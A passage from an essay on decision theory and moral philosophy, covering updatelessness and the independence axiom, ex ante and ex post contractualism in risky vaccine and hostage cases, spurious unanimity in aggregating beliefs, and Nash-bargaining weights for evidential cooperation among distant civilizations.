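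This fully answers the trader, but it does not make Bob any happier in Atlanta. He has 1 there, and he is giving up 1.5 because of a job he didn't get.

If Bob could compensate Alice, they could both do better. With Boston as the fallback, he could promise her enough to raise her expectation by 0.25 while lowering his own by the same amount. They would then expect 2.25 and 8.25, each more than under the Atlanta policy. Garrabrant agrees that a couple who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximize the sum and compensate each other afterwards. He chose a decision as large as where to live because nothing Bob could offer would obviously make up for it.

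A critic can also reproduce the couple's behaviour without giving up expected utility, by letting the value of a city depend on whether the couple lives there after a failed application. Suppose California is worth 10 to the couple, Atlanta after a failed application 3 and Boston after a failed application 2, while Boston is worth more than Atlanta if they never applied. The policy with Atlanta is then worth 8.6 and the policy with Boston 8.4. The couple turns down the second trade because 3 is more than 2. Their choices satisfy independence because living in Atlanta after a failed application is a different outcome from living there without having applied.

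For this one choice, the event-dependent function gives the same result as updatelessness. But the value it assigns to living in Atlanta after a failed application must also vary with how likely success had been, just as the harm of being passed over had to vary with Bob's odds. Under the product, Atlanta is the better of the two fallbacks only if the chance of an offer is above two-ninths. If the chance had been 10%, the policy with Boston would score 6.5 and the policy with Atlanta about 5.5. The critic can build this dependence into the function, but then needs the product, or something like it, to determine the values.

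### Dai's copies

The link between updatelessness and independence goes back to *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), in which Wei Dai questioned whether independence applies to uncertainty about where or when one is in the world, as opposed to what the world is like. Dai thought independence reasonable for ordinary uncertainty, because only one possible world is actual and what happens in the others need not affect it. This reasoning does not carry over to indexical uncertainty, because two places in the same world are both actual.

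In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works. Since you and the copy will reason alike, you should press C. If exactly one vaccine works and you have no idea which, A and B each have a 50% chance of achieving this, and C is certain to achieve it.

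To you, C looks like a coin toss between A and B, because you are as likely to be the original as the copy. C is better than either, as the toss is in Diamond's example, but for a different reason. The two vaccinations both take place and together cover both possibilities, so they complement each other as wine and steak do, whereas Ann's win on heads and Bob's win on tails can't both happen. An expected-utility maximizer who assigns utilities to whole worlds, including what happens to both copies, will also press C. Dai notes that the probability of being the original then plays no role in the decision.

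His example therefore shows that independence fails for choices described from one copy's point of view, but it doesn't show that independence fails for choices between whole worlds. Vladimir Nesov replied that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds could bargain with each other. Dai wrote up updateless decision theory two months later, partly because of this exchange.

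The standard example for that theory is *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of $4,950. Once the coin lands tails, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. One of Dai's commenters insisted that you should then keep the money because the game is over.

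The person who pays satisfies independence, at least over policies, since they pick the policy with the highest expected value. So being updateless does not by itself give anyone a reason to prefer a toss or to choose Atlanta. A utilitarian couple could be updateless and still move to Boston. But updatelessness lets people who already care about fairness across possible worlds act on that concern without losing money to a trader.

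### The 2026 debate

*On The Independence Axiom* claims more than this. It compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before it turned out to be optional. Hammond's two premises, consequentialism and dynamic consistency, imply independence, but an agent needs only dynamic consistency to keep a trader from exploiting it, so it can safely drop consequentialism. Edward McClennen defended this approach, called resolute choice, in 1990. The essay also draws on a December 2022 comment by Garrabrant that every argument for expected utility he knows of assumes that people stop caring about possible worlds once they have ruled them out.

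The logical point is correct, but the essay's further argument that agents who judge whole plans will tend to violate independence is weaker. The essay discusses a 2012 defence of expected utility by Benja Fallenstein, who imagines a genie that reasons perfectly about probabilities and chooses among plans that cover every situation. The genie never revises its plan, yet it can satisfy independence, and one commenter observes that any dynamically consistent agent sticks to its plan.

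Elliott Thornley, following Johan Gustafsson, objects that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences when the time comes, which seems irrational, or change its preferences to suit the plan, which does not defend the preferences it had. Another commenter makes the first point more bluntly, saying that an agent who ignores what is best from here on gives up gains it could have had. Thornley also corrects the essay's account of sophisticated choosers. They avoid paying a trader twice, but they can still end up paying for something they could have kept for free, and the essay now says so.

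The essay's author responds to Gustafsson's dilemma in a comment replying to Thornley, saying that some agents only ever had preferences about the whole course of events. Such an agent wants the same thing at every step, so it neither overrides a preference nor changes one. This reply may or may not work for investors, whom the essay is mainly about, but it suits Machina's mother. She wanted her children to have equal chances, and she still wants that when she refuses to toss again.

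It suits the couple less well. Their joint ranking stays the same after the bad news, but Bob would now rather live in Boston, so he has to act against his own preference to keep to it. The consistency of the joint ranking is not enough to show why he should. He needs a reason to regard himself as bound by a policy that would have served him well if things had turned out differently, and the obvious candidate is that he agreed to it, or would have.

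## What agreement before the outcome can justify

Alice could tell Bob that he agreed to the Atlanta policy, that he would have agreed to it if they had discussed it, or that it was good for him in expectation. One of these claims can be true when another is false. Making Atlanta the fallback instead of Boston lowered Bob's expected utility, so Alice can call the policy good for him in expectation only by comparing it with having no agreement. If Bob has to stay in Atlanta, it is because he accepted the city, or would have accepted it, as part of a compromise.

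Expected benefit often justifies little without consent. Suppose a friend takes $100 from your wallet without asking and stakes it on a coin toss that pays $300 on heads. The bet raises your expected wealth by $50. If the coin lands tails, your friend can't answer your complaint by pointing this out, though they could if you had asked for the bet. Expected benefit counts for more when nobody can ask the person affected, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient.

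In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) distinguishes what people decide from what they prefer, and what they prefer from what is better for them. Voters may unanimously elect a candidate for tactical reasons, even though some of them like that candidate least. The election is democratically legitimate, but the voters did not all prefer the winner. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better on the whole. Ex ante Pareto, stated in terms of expected utilities, concerns how well people can expect to fare, so the fact that people decided something can't justify it.

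Hypothetical consent is weaker than a promise. If Bob never agreed to anything, Alice has no promise to hold him to. But if he would have agreed, that may still be evidence that the terms were fair, and contractualists use hypothetical consent in roughly this way. Harsanyi appealed to the choices of people who don't know who they will be. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* quotes Brian Barry's objection that nobody had given an adequate reason to identify moral judgements with choices made in such ignorance.

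According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and never add them up. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) repeats Scanlon's best-known example, in which a technician is suffering painful electric shocks and can be saved only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but none has a complaint nearly as strong as his. The view is less clear when nobody knows who will suffer, because one can measure a complaint by the risk a person faces or by the harm that eventually occurs.

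### One million children

In an example from *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015), a virus will kill one million children unless they get a vaccine, and only one kind of vaccine can be produced. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) adds the vaccine in the last row of the table and suggests utilities of 10 for a healthy life, 8 for life with one paralysed leg and 0 for death.

| Vaccine | What happens | Each child's expected utility |
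|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 8 |
| Independent risks | Each child separately has a 0.1% chance of dying | 9.99 |
| Known victims | 1,000 children, already identified, die | 0 for them, 10 for the rest |
| Unknown victims | 1,000 children die because of a genetic trait, but nobody can tell which | 9.99 |

Frick defends ex ante contractualism, which discounts each complaint by the improbability of the harm. He would choose independent risks over the paralysing vaccine. If only one child needed a vaccine, and we cared only about that child, we would accept a 0.1% risk of death to avoid certain paralysis. The same reasoning applies to each of the million children. Whatever happens, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child given what we knew, which we couldn't say if we had chosen the paralysing vaccine.

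Ex post contractualists, including Michael Otsuka and Scanlon in his original work, do not discount the complaint of whoever ends up dying. As Zameska describes the view, the outcome counts at its full value, however improbable it was. With independent risks, about 1,000 children will die, and at least one almost certainly will. A child who dies loses 8 compared with the paralysing vaccine, while a child who would have been healthy loses only 2 if we choose the paralysing vaccine. The strongest complaint is therefore against the risky vaccine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument from full information also supports choosing the paralysing vaccine.

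Frick objects that the ex post view treats independent risks like known victims. He distinguishes knowing that someone will die from knowing that a particular person will die. Choosing the vaccine with known victims means telling 1,000 particular families that their children will die so that others can walk normally. When the risks are independent, we could not tell any family this. Rahul Kumar also holds an ex ante view. Scanlon has since moved away from the ex post view, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

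The ex post view may also forbid too much. If a country allows driving, someone will almost certainly die on the roads, and that person's complaint is stronger than any commuter's complaint about having to walk. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualists' truly non-aggregative principles work only in a few unusual cases. Most ordinary conduct imposes some risk on others, and these principles would rule out all of it.

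### The victim nobody can name

The vaccine with unknown victims is a harder case for Frick. Every child expects 9.99 from it, so he has to permit it, although he forbids the vaccine with known victims. Rüger doubts that knowing who will die can matter so much. Suppose there are two such vaccines, each fatal to a different group of 1,000 unknown children. We pick one, and before anyone gets it, the list of its victims turns up. An ex ante contractualist should now switch to the other vaccine, because it still exposes each child to only a small risk. But neither vaccine has changed, and switching just moves the deaths to other children. The mother who refused to toss her coin again would presumably refuse to switch too.

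Rüger has another case in which ignorance changes the ex ante verdict. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass, and if he shoots at it, the person inside will die. The other 25 are made of thicker glass, which will stop the bullets but shatter, disfiguring the hostages and lowering each one's utility from 10 to 9.5. You must choose whether he shoots at the one box or the other 25. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary glass box, both kinds of contractualist tell you to save her, because she would lose 10 and each of the others would lose only 0.5.

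Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage's expected utility is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view therefore implies that you should let the person in the weak box die. When everyone is equally likely to be in every position, each person's expected utility is the average, so the ex ante contractualist ranks the options as a utilitarian would. This is a serious problem for a theory whose main attraction was that it did not let small losses add up to outweigh a death.

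Frick can reply that we can justify the choice to each hostage, since all of them face the same odds and would accept them. He says something similar about a vaccine whose victims could be identified only at great expense. Given reasonable limits on what we can spend to identify them, we may tell each child that the vaccine will very likely benefit them. The reply is good if the aim is to tell everyone something true beforehand. It is less convincing as an answer to the person in the weak box, who was going to die once you made that choice.

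The difference between consent and expected benefit also matters in a case from Kowalczyk (2022). Three people are trapped in suitcases, two on a track in the path of a runaway trolley and one on a footbridge above. The suitcases have been shuffled. If you topple the suitcase on the footbridge to stop the trolley, each person's chance of dying falls from two-thirds to one-third. People who think it wrong to push a stranger off a bridge to save two others may not think that shuffling the suitcases makes it right. They would probably feel differently if all three had shouted that they wanted you to do it.

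Steuwer looks for a position between the two camps, using a series of cases from Otsuka. A comet carries a deadly pathogen, and the government can stop it in a way that will cost a particular man in Florida his leg. The alternative puts 40 million Californians at risk in one of three ways:

- A dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition.
- A giant roulette wheel will pick one Californian at random and kill them.
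- A separate gun points at each Californian, with a one in 40 million chance of firing.

Each Californian faces the same tiny risk in every case, so a contractualist who discounts complaints as Frick does would spare the man's leg. Otsuka would sacrifice the leg rather than allow either the dust cloud or the wheel. Steuwer agrees about the dust cloud, because the person with the predisposition already exists and is certain to die. But Steuwer permits the government to use the wheel, because the victim isn't determined until it stops, so nobody can truthfully say beforehand that they face certain death.

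This explains why unknown victims seem so similar to known ones, since their genes already determine who will die. But much then depends on whether an event is undetermined or merely unknown. Steuwer has to count the loser's complaint in full if a fair coin has already landed under a cup, but he discounts it if the coin has yet to be tossed. Frick and Rüger both deny that this difference matters morally. Undetermined outcomes may also be rare in practice, because whether a vaccine works for a child probably depends mostly on facts about that child's body.

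With the guns, there is a 63% chance that at least one person will die. An ex post contractualist could count the victim's complaint only when a death is certain, but then even a minute chance that the roulette wheel picks nobody would remove the complaint altogether. Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should instead consider "the worst-off Californian", whoever that turns out to be, and discount this person's complaint by the 37% chance that nobody dies. This partly answers Fried's objection. A single car journey is very unlikely to kill anyone, so the worst-off person's complaint against it is small, but a policy of allowing millions of journeys remains hard to defend.

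Contractualists of either kind may also accept Ann and Bob's coin toss. If Ann wins, Bob has 1.5 less than he would have had under the safe share. If the group chooses the safe share instead, the person who would have won the toss has 2.5 less. This second loss is larger, so if complaints depend only on how much people lose, the toss is easier to justify than the safe share, even after Bob has lost. To favour the safe share, a contractualist has to add that Bob's complaint is stronger because he ends up with nothing.

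### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Nobody disputes the size of the risks that the children and the hostages face. When people do disagree about the odds, they can all expect to gain from the same bet, even if it is certain to end in disaster for one of them. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) opens with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing. The duel is worthwhile only for someone whose chance of winning is above five-sixths, which can't be true of both men. But if each puts his own chance at 85%, each expects to gain 0.1, although their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins.

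The 2004 paper argues that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to think the duel is good, though it does not claim that society should forbid it. The survivor can truthfully tell the loser's family that the loser agreed to fight, but not that the fight was a good bet for both men.

Mongin calls agreement spurious unanimity when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and ideas that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The others expect only a little more convenience and are glad that the old way of life will survive. An international organization is willing to pay for the bridge. Mongin thinks it should give the people's unanimity no weight. The fact that people want the bridge does not by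 itself give an observer a reason to prefer it, and their reasons for wanting it conflict.

A vote might still make the bridge legitimate, even if the voters' unanimity doesn't show that the bridge is desirable. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) has a similar example, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all favour a rule requiring a two-thirds majority, because each side thinks that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Whichever side loses can hardly complain about a rule it voted for, but the unanimous vote doesn't show that the rule serves everyone's interests.

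The simplest remedy is to apply the Pareto principle only where people agree on the probabilities. The 2004 paper proves that, under this restricted principle, society's utility function must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities must be a weighted sum of individual probabilities. For example, suppose everyone thinks that rain has a probability of one-half. Then everyone is indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so it must give rain a probability of one-half. The rest of the proof extends this to other probabilities. In the duel, averaging the two men's beliefs with equal weights gives each man an even chance of winning and an expected loss of 2.

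Mongin shows that even shared probabilities can mislead. Suppose an urn has 10% white balls, and two people each draw one, look at it in private and put it back. A bet pays each person 1 if exactly one of them drew white and costs each person 1 otherwise. If both drew white, each thinks there is a 90% chance that the other did not, so each expects to gain 0.8. An observer who knows that both want the bet can work out that both drew white and are certain to lose. The two people agree on the odds and have the same interests. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) treats this as a further kind of spurious unanimity, known as complementary ignorance, and notes that the restricted principle would still require society to follow their shared preference.

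Others restrict the principle differently. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, require that some single belief would make the proposal attractive to everyone if they all held it, even if nobody does. No such belief exists for the duel. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, count only agreement that rests on beliefs society considers reasonable, and this again leads society to average beliefs and utilities separately. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that even if society is allowed more flexible preferences, the unrestricted principle can force it to ignore some people, so such restrictions are still needed.

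Spurious unanimity can arise even when people have identical beliefs, if those beliefs are imprecise. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura 2025) gives an example in which two politicians both think the probability of a certain state is between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give the first politician 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and the second −70 in that state and 30 otherwise. Neither will say that the status quo, worth 0 to both, is at least as good as the reform, because for each of them the reform has a positive expected value at some probability in that range.

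Kurata and Nakamura's Pareto* condition requires society to respect this shared reluctance: if nobody judges one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. But the reform leaves the two politicians worse off by a total of 40 in both states, so a society that weights them equally must prefer the status quo, which Pareto* forbids. Kurata and Nakamura prove that when people's tastes are sufficiently diverse, society can respect all their tastes under Pareto* only if everyone shares a single precise probability. They therefore apply Pareto* only where people agree on which outcomes are better. However we choose one plausible probability from each person, society must then treat some weighted average of the chosen probabilities as plausible too.

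*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura 2026) assumes that the probabilities are known and that people are unsure only of their own tastes. Pareto* is then much less troublesome and leads to weighted sums of utilities. The paper also considers a weaker condition, Non-Reversal. If everyone prefers A to B, society must not prefer B to A, but it may decline to rank them. The 2004 paper treats the duel similarly, neither endorsing nor opposing the gentlemen's preference.

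Ann and Bob agree about the odds but want opposite results. Mongin considers a strict test on which unanimity counts only if people agree about the outcomes as well as the probabilities. Ann and Bob's preference for the toss over the safe share would fail that test but satisfy the 2013 paper's restriction. The paper treats conflicting tastes differently from conflicting beliefs, on the ground that tastes cannot be wrong. That seems right for Ann and Bob, who each want the prize for an ordinary reason. Belief disagreement therefore limits what ex ante Pareto can justify, but it does not explain why anyone should override Ann and Bob's preference for the toss.

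### Ms Smith and Ms Jones

Another difficulty remains even when everybody agrees on the odds. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's expected utility can depend on how we describe them. In *Frege's Puzzle*, a doctor, Penelope, is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of a medicine. A full dose is worth 10 to either of them, half a dose 4 and no dose 0. The receptionist says that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is running late. Penelope doesn't know which of them is Alice. She can give the whole dose to the patient who arrived first or split it between the two.

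| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both policies affect the same two people. First come, first served is better for both if Penelope thinks of them as Alice and Belinda, but much worse for one of them if she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. The numbers for Ms Smith and Ms Jones can be expected values rather than final outcomes. If the full dose works only 90% of the time, Ms Smith expects 9 and Alice expects 4.5, and the two descriptions still give different results.

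It is hard to find a neutral reason to prefer one pair of names. How much Penelope knows about Ms Smith or Alice can't settle the choice, because ex ante Pareto is supposed to protect people she knows nothing about. Insisting on proper names doesn't help, because she can decide to call whoever arrived first "Frank". She also can't require a name to pick out the same person in every possibility she considers, because that would exclude either "Ms Smith" or "Alice", and she can't tell which. Mahtani concludes that any choice of special names would itself be a moral choice.

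Steuwer's theory amounts to such a choice, since it allows only descriptions that earlier events have tied to a particular person. That rules out "the loser of tomorrow's toss" but allows "the patient in the waiting room", so Ms Jones would have a full complaint against first come, first served.

The principle becomes far too strong if a policy counts as better for everyone whenever it is better under at least one way of naming them. Suppose an unrelated coin has landed out of sight, and we call Ann "Heads" and Bob "Tails" if it shows heads, and swap the names if it shows tails. If the group gives Ann the prize of 4 for certain, Heads and Tails each expect 2, which is more than the 1.5 they would get from the safe share. The group could then tell Bob that everyone expected to gain, although it knew he would get nothing. Similar ways of naming people can spread any total evenly, so in nearly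 all cases this version of the principle favours the policy with the larger expected sum.

The same relabelling is a problem for Diamond. Giving Ann the prize outright is unfair to Bob, but if a coin toss decides which of them is called "Heads" and which "Tails", then Heads and Tails have equal chances of getting it. A fair toss for the prize gives Ann and Bob equal chances but gives "the winner" and "the loser" very unequal ones. Anyone who thinks that fairness requires equal expected utilities has to explain why they should be equal under the names "Ann" and "Bob" rather than under these other labels.

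Mahtani prefers to require that a policy be better under every way of naming people. As an earlier section explained, ex ante Pareto then no longer favours the toss over the safe share. The requirement also weakens the principle when only one person bears a risk. When Robinson and Friday start out equal, Robinson's climb raises his own expected utility and leaves Friday's unchanged, but it lowers the expected utility of whoever turns out to be worse off. If we name that person "Hal", the principle no longer favours the climb. Egalitarians should welcome this result because it undermines the restricted Pareto principle that led Fleurbaey back to a weighted sum. But it is odd that a made-up name that could refer to either Robinson or Friday should count against a risk that only Robinson takes.

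Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, thinks the requirement is too strong for a similar reason. Suppose a full dose of medicine is worth 1 to either patient and half a dose only 0.01. A coin toss for the full dose gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5, so both would much rather have the toss than half a dose each. Call whoever will get the medicine "Ms Lucky" and the other patient "Ms Unlucky". Ms Unlucky would prefer the half dose, so the principle no longer favours the toss. Bovens objects that introducing two names should not deprive a fair lottery of this support. Mahtani's principle doesn't oppose the lottery, and one can still defend the lottery by its larger total utility, but both egalitarians and utilitarians would expect a principle about everyone's prospects to apply here.

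Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also defend ex ante Pareto in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025). They argue that the puzzle has a better solution, similar to a standard one in the logic of knowledge, and that even if unsolved it would have only a limited effect on ethics and welfare economics. Mahtani's practical advice in *Names that contain multitudes* is more modest than her principle. She suggests that policymakers ask how they are describing the people affected and whether another description would change the decision.

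Thinking about consent suggests another way to choose descriptions, based on what people know about themselves. Ms Jones knows that she is late, so she would refuse if Penelope asked her to accept first come, first served, even though Penelope can't tell whether she is Alice. Ann and Bob don't know beforehand who will win, so both would accept the toss. This rule gives the verdict Bovens wants about lotteries, and it doesn't let Penelope use her own ignorance alone as an excuse. Its drawback is that the hostages in the opaque boxes would accept the shot that kills one of them. The rule is also hard to apply when the parties can't ask one another anything and know each other only by type.

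## Compromises among agents who cannot interact

In acausal trade, no party can ask the others for consent, make them an offer or check whether they kept their side of a bargain. Each party helps the others only because it infers that agents who reason the same way will help in return. So no promise can make such a compromise fair to someone who does badly out of it.

### One's own choice as evidence

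*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduces the idea with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike about odd problems each get the same letter and must reply without communicating. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the other 19 people $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. Each person gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. Yet whatever the others do, each person is $5 better off defecting.

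Now suppose the other 19 are exact copies of you in the same circumstances. They will almost certainly choose as you do, so you can expect $38 if you cooperate and $5 if you defect. Even if they aren't exact copies, cooperating can still be better. If your cooperating makes each of the others 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate, you can expect an extra $7.60 from them, which is more than the $5 you give up. The break-even point is about 13 percentage points.

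An agent who follows evidential decision theory counts this kind of evidence when choosing. One who follows standard causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes, and therefore defects. Anyone who accepts the causal view here has little reason to join the compromises discussed below, however fair their terms.

On Earth the argument rarely matters, because people usually have better evidence about what others will do. But the universe may be vast or infinite, with many civilizations that can never affect each other. Evidential cooperation in large worlds is the proposal that agents in such civilizations should take each other's values into account. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. This person can either reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1, or create a thriving society that agents elsewhere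 would value at 100. Far away, someone who cares about art lives in a world full of art and suffering, and could easily relieve the suffering. If the two reason alike, each one's choice to help the other is evidence that the other will help too.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats evidential cooperation as a special case of acausal trade. In other cases, agents might work out each other's decisions by simulating each other, which is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. Evidential cooperation relies on similarity between agents instead, so humans might be capable of it. But it is hard to say how much one person's choice reveals about a merely similar agent, especially when that agent is trying to answer the same question. Treutlein leaves this problem open. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on the subject up to 2025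 but says that it is not currently one of the center's priorities.

### Why everyone needs the same weights

Agents who have decided to cooperate still need to know how much to do for each other. In an example from Treutlein, with the names changed, Ann has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. They live in regions that cannot affect each other, but each cares about what happens in both. Each unit spent on Ann's values gives her a utility of 1. Bob's values have diminishing returns, so spending x units on them in a region gives him a utility of √(2x).

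| Plan | Ann spends on Bob's values | Bob spends on his own values | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Same weights | 1.85 | 1.85 | 11.3 | 3.85 |
| Different weights | 2.7 | 1 | 11.3 | 3.74 |

With the same weights, both agents maximize Ann's utility plus 1.92 times Bob's. In the last row, Ann gives Bob's utility a weight of 2.32 and Bob gives it 1.41. Both plans devote 3.7 units to Bob's values, but the last one puts too much of this in Ann's region, where an extra unit does him less good. Moving 0.85 of these units from Ann's region to Bob's would help Bob without making Ann worse off.

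Treutlein proves the general result for agents whose utility is the sum of contributions from each region. If all of them maximize the same weighted sum, with positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If two agents use different weights and the trade-offs in every region are smooth, the outcome is not Pareto optimal. Where trade-offs have kinks, the outcome may still be Pareto optimal if the weights differ slightly. The result doesn't cover agents who care about average well-being across the universe, since the value they place on one region depends on the others.

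Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of utilities from axioms that a group's ranking should satisfy. Scattered agents who cannot interact have no group to do the ranking, but they need a common weighted sum because they would otherwise waste opportunities to help each other.

### Types and beliefs

An agent in a distant region doesn't know who else exists or what they want. Treutlein therefore assigns each region a type, which specifies its civilization's values and what that civilization can do for itself and others. All agents know the common prior, a joint probability distribution over combinations of types. Each agent then learns its own type and updates its beliefs about the other regions.

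Suppose there are n regions and a plan that tells each type what to do. Let u(s, t) be the utility that a region of type s produces for type t under the plan. Let p(s | t) be the probability that an agent of type t assigns to another region's being of type s. Then type t's expected utility is

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(s | t) u(s, t),

where the sum runs over all types s. The term u(t, t) is what the agent does for its own values at home, and the rest is what it expects from the other regions. If n is very large, what happens at home hardly matters.

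In one of Treutlein's examples, each region's agent is one of two equally likely types. Each region can produce a value of 3 for its own type and nothing for the other, or 2 for both. Suppose that agents of both types choose alike. With two regions, the shared option gives each agent an expected 2 + 2 = 4, while the selfish option gives 3 from the agent's own region and an average of 1.5 from the other, for a total of 4.5. With ten regions, the shared option gives 20 and the selfish one 16.5. The shared option is better for each agent when there are more than three regions.

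The gains also depend on how likely agents think it is that others have different values. Treutlein considers two types whose utilities grow with the square root of the resources spent on them. If each thinks another region is equally likely to be either type, compromise raises expected utility by 41%. If each puts only a 25% chance on the other type, the gain falls to about 5%. The proportional drop is smaller if utilities are logarithmic and resources are plentiful. With a billion units, the gain falls from 93% to 30%.

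### How to choose the weights

The theorem requires everyone to use the same weights but doesn't determine which ones. Oesterheld wants them to be impartial and suggests, among other options, rescaling people's utility functions so that they all have the same variance. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord support this method for voting because, under certain assumptions, it gives everyone an equal chance of changing the result.

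Treutlein objects that variance normalization can make someone worse off than having no compromise. Suppose Ann can give up 1 unit so that Bob gains 3. Bob's only alternative to acting selfishly would cost him 1 and Ann 3, so he can't benefit Ann in return. If all four combinations of choices are equally likely, their utilities have the same variance, and normalizing doesn't change their relative scale. Maximizing the normalized sum therefore requires Ann to make the sacrifice, which leaves her 1 unit worse off than she would be without a compromise.

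Treutlein instead proposes choosing the outcome first and working out the weights from it. He favors the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the Nash product discussed earlier, with each agent's utility measured from the disagreement point. In the resource example, it selects the plan in the second row, where Ann gains 1.3 and Bob gains 0.69. If everyone can gain at once, as Treutlein assumes, the solution always gives each agent some gain.

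Treutlein also needs a solution that distant agents are likely to find for themselves. The Nash solution is simple, follows from a few plausible axioms and emerges from standard models in which bargainers take turns making offers. This makes it a natural Schelling point, a solution that people choose without communicating because they expect others to choose it too. Treutlein's search found more than ten times as many papers on bargaining models for the Nash solution as for its main rival, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. He admits that this may be because Nash is famous and his solution came first. The search results are weak evidence about what alien civilizations would choose, and the solution's simplicity is a better argument.

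Evidential reasoning alone doesn't narrow the choice of compromise much. Treutlein adapts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's action is the best one given what that action reveals about the others. He proves that any plan qualifies if every type does at least as well under it as when everyone acts selfishly, a condition that many very unequal plans meet.

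The Nash solution has its own problems with fairness. In a three-player example, Ann and Bob can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The Nash solution gives them 4.33 each and gives 5.67 to Carol, who does little for them. Ann and Bob have an incentive to leave her out, and Treutlein thinks fairness is also a reason not to give a lot to players who contribute little. Oesterheld views such players more generously, because helping someone who can't help you may be evidence that others, whom you can't help, will help you.

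### Three moments at which to judge a compromise

An agent can evaluate a compromise ex ante, before it knows its own values; interim, when it knows them but not what the other regions contain; or ex post, when it knows everything. Treutlein's formula gives interim expected utilities. He chose the interim stage because it lets agents of different types have different beliefs.

The ten-region example shows how much the choice matters if one type is more common. The following calculation changes Treutlein's odds, giving each region an independent 70% chance of being the common type. The shared option always gives each agent 20.

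| Moment | Everyone acts selfishly | Everyone takes the shared option |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 18.66 | 20 |
| Interim, common type | 21.9 | 20 |
| Interim, rare type | 11.1 | 20 |
| Ex post, common type in 6 regions | 18 | 20 |
| Ex post, common type in 8 regions | 24 | 20 |

The last two rows show the common type's utility. An agent that doesn't yet know its values should accept the compromise. Once it learns it is of the common type, it expects to lose by cooperating. It may later discover that only six regions share its values, in which case the compromise would have been better.

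The ex ante figure averages the two interim figures, which assumes that a unit of utility for one type can be compared with a unit for the other. The interim comparison doesn't need this assumption. An updateless agent may still accept the shared option after learning that it is of the common type. Treutlein doesn't settle whether agents should update on their own values, but says that even updateless agents have some prior beliefs, and that a trade must benefit them according to those beliefs.

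Different terms could satisfy both types at the interim stage. Suppose agents of the rare type always choose the shared option, and agents of the common type choose it half the time. The common type then expects 23.65 and the rare type 13.7, so both expect more than they would without a compromise. The Nash solution selects this kind of outcome. It requires less of the common type because that type has less to gain.

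The common prior has two jobs here. It lets each agent work out what agents of other types believe, and therefore whether they would gain from a proposal. It also provides weights for the Nash solution. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in 1972 that each type's gain should have an exponent equal to its prior probability. If each type's expected utility is x(t) and its disagreement utility is d(t), the compromise maximizes the product of

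(x(t) − d(t))^p(t)

over all types. With these weights, the common type in the example takes the shared option about 43% of the time. With equal weights it would do so about 52% of the time.

With Harsanyi and Selten's weights, describing a type as two types with the same values and options does not increase its influence. Treutlein adds that the weights seem fair ex ante, since a more probable type occupies more regions in expectation. The resulting rule is a hybrid that uses ex ante probabilities to weight gains that agents assess at the interim stage. Treutlein also calls the common prior unrealistic, at least for humans, and it is hard to see how civilizations with no contact would share one.

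### When chances become shares

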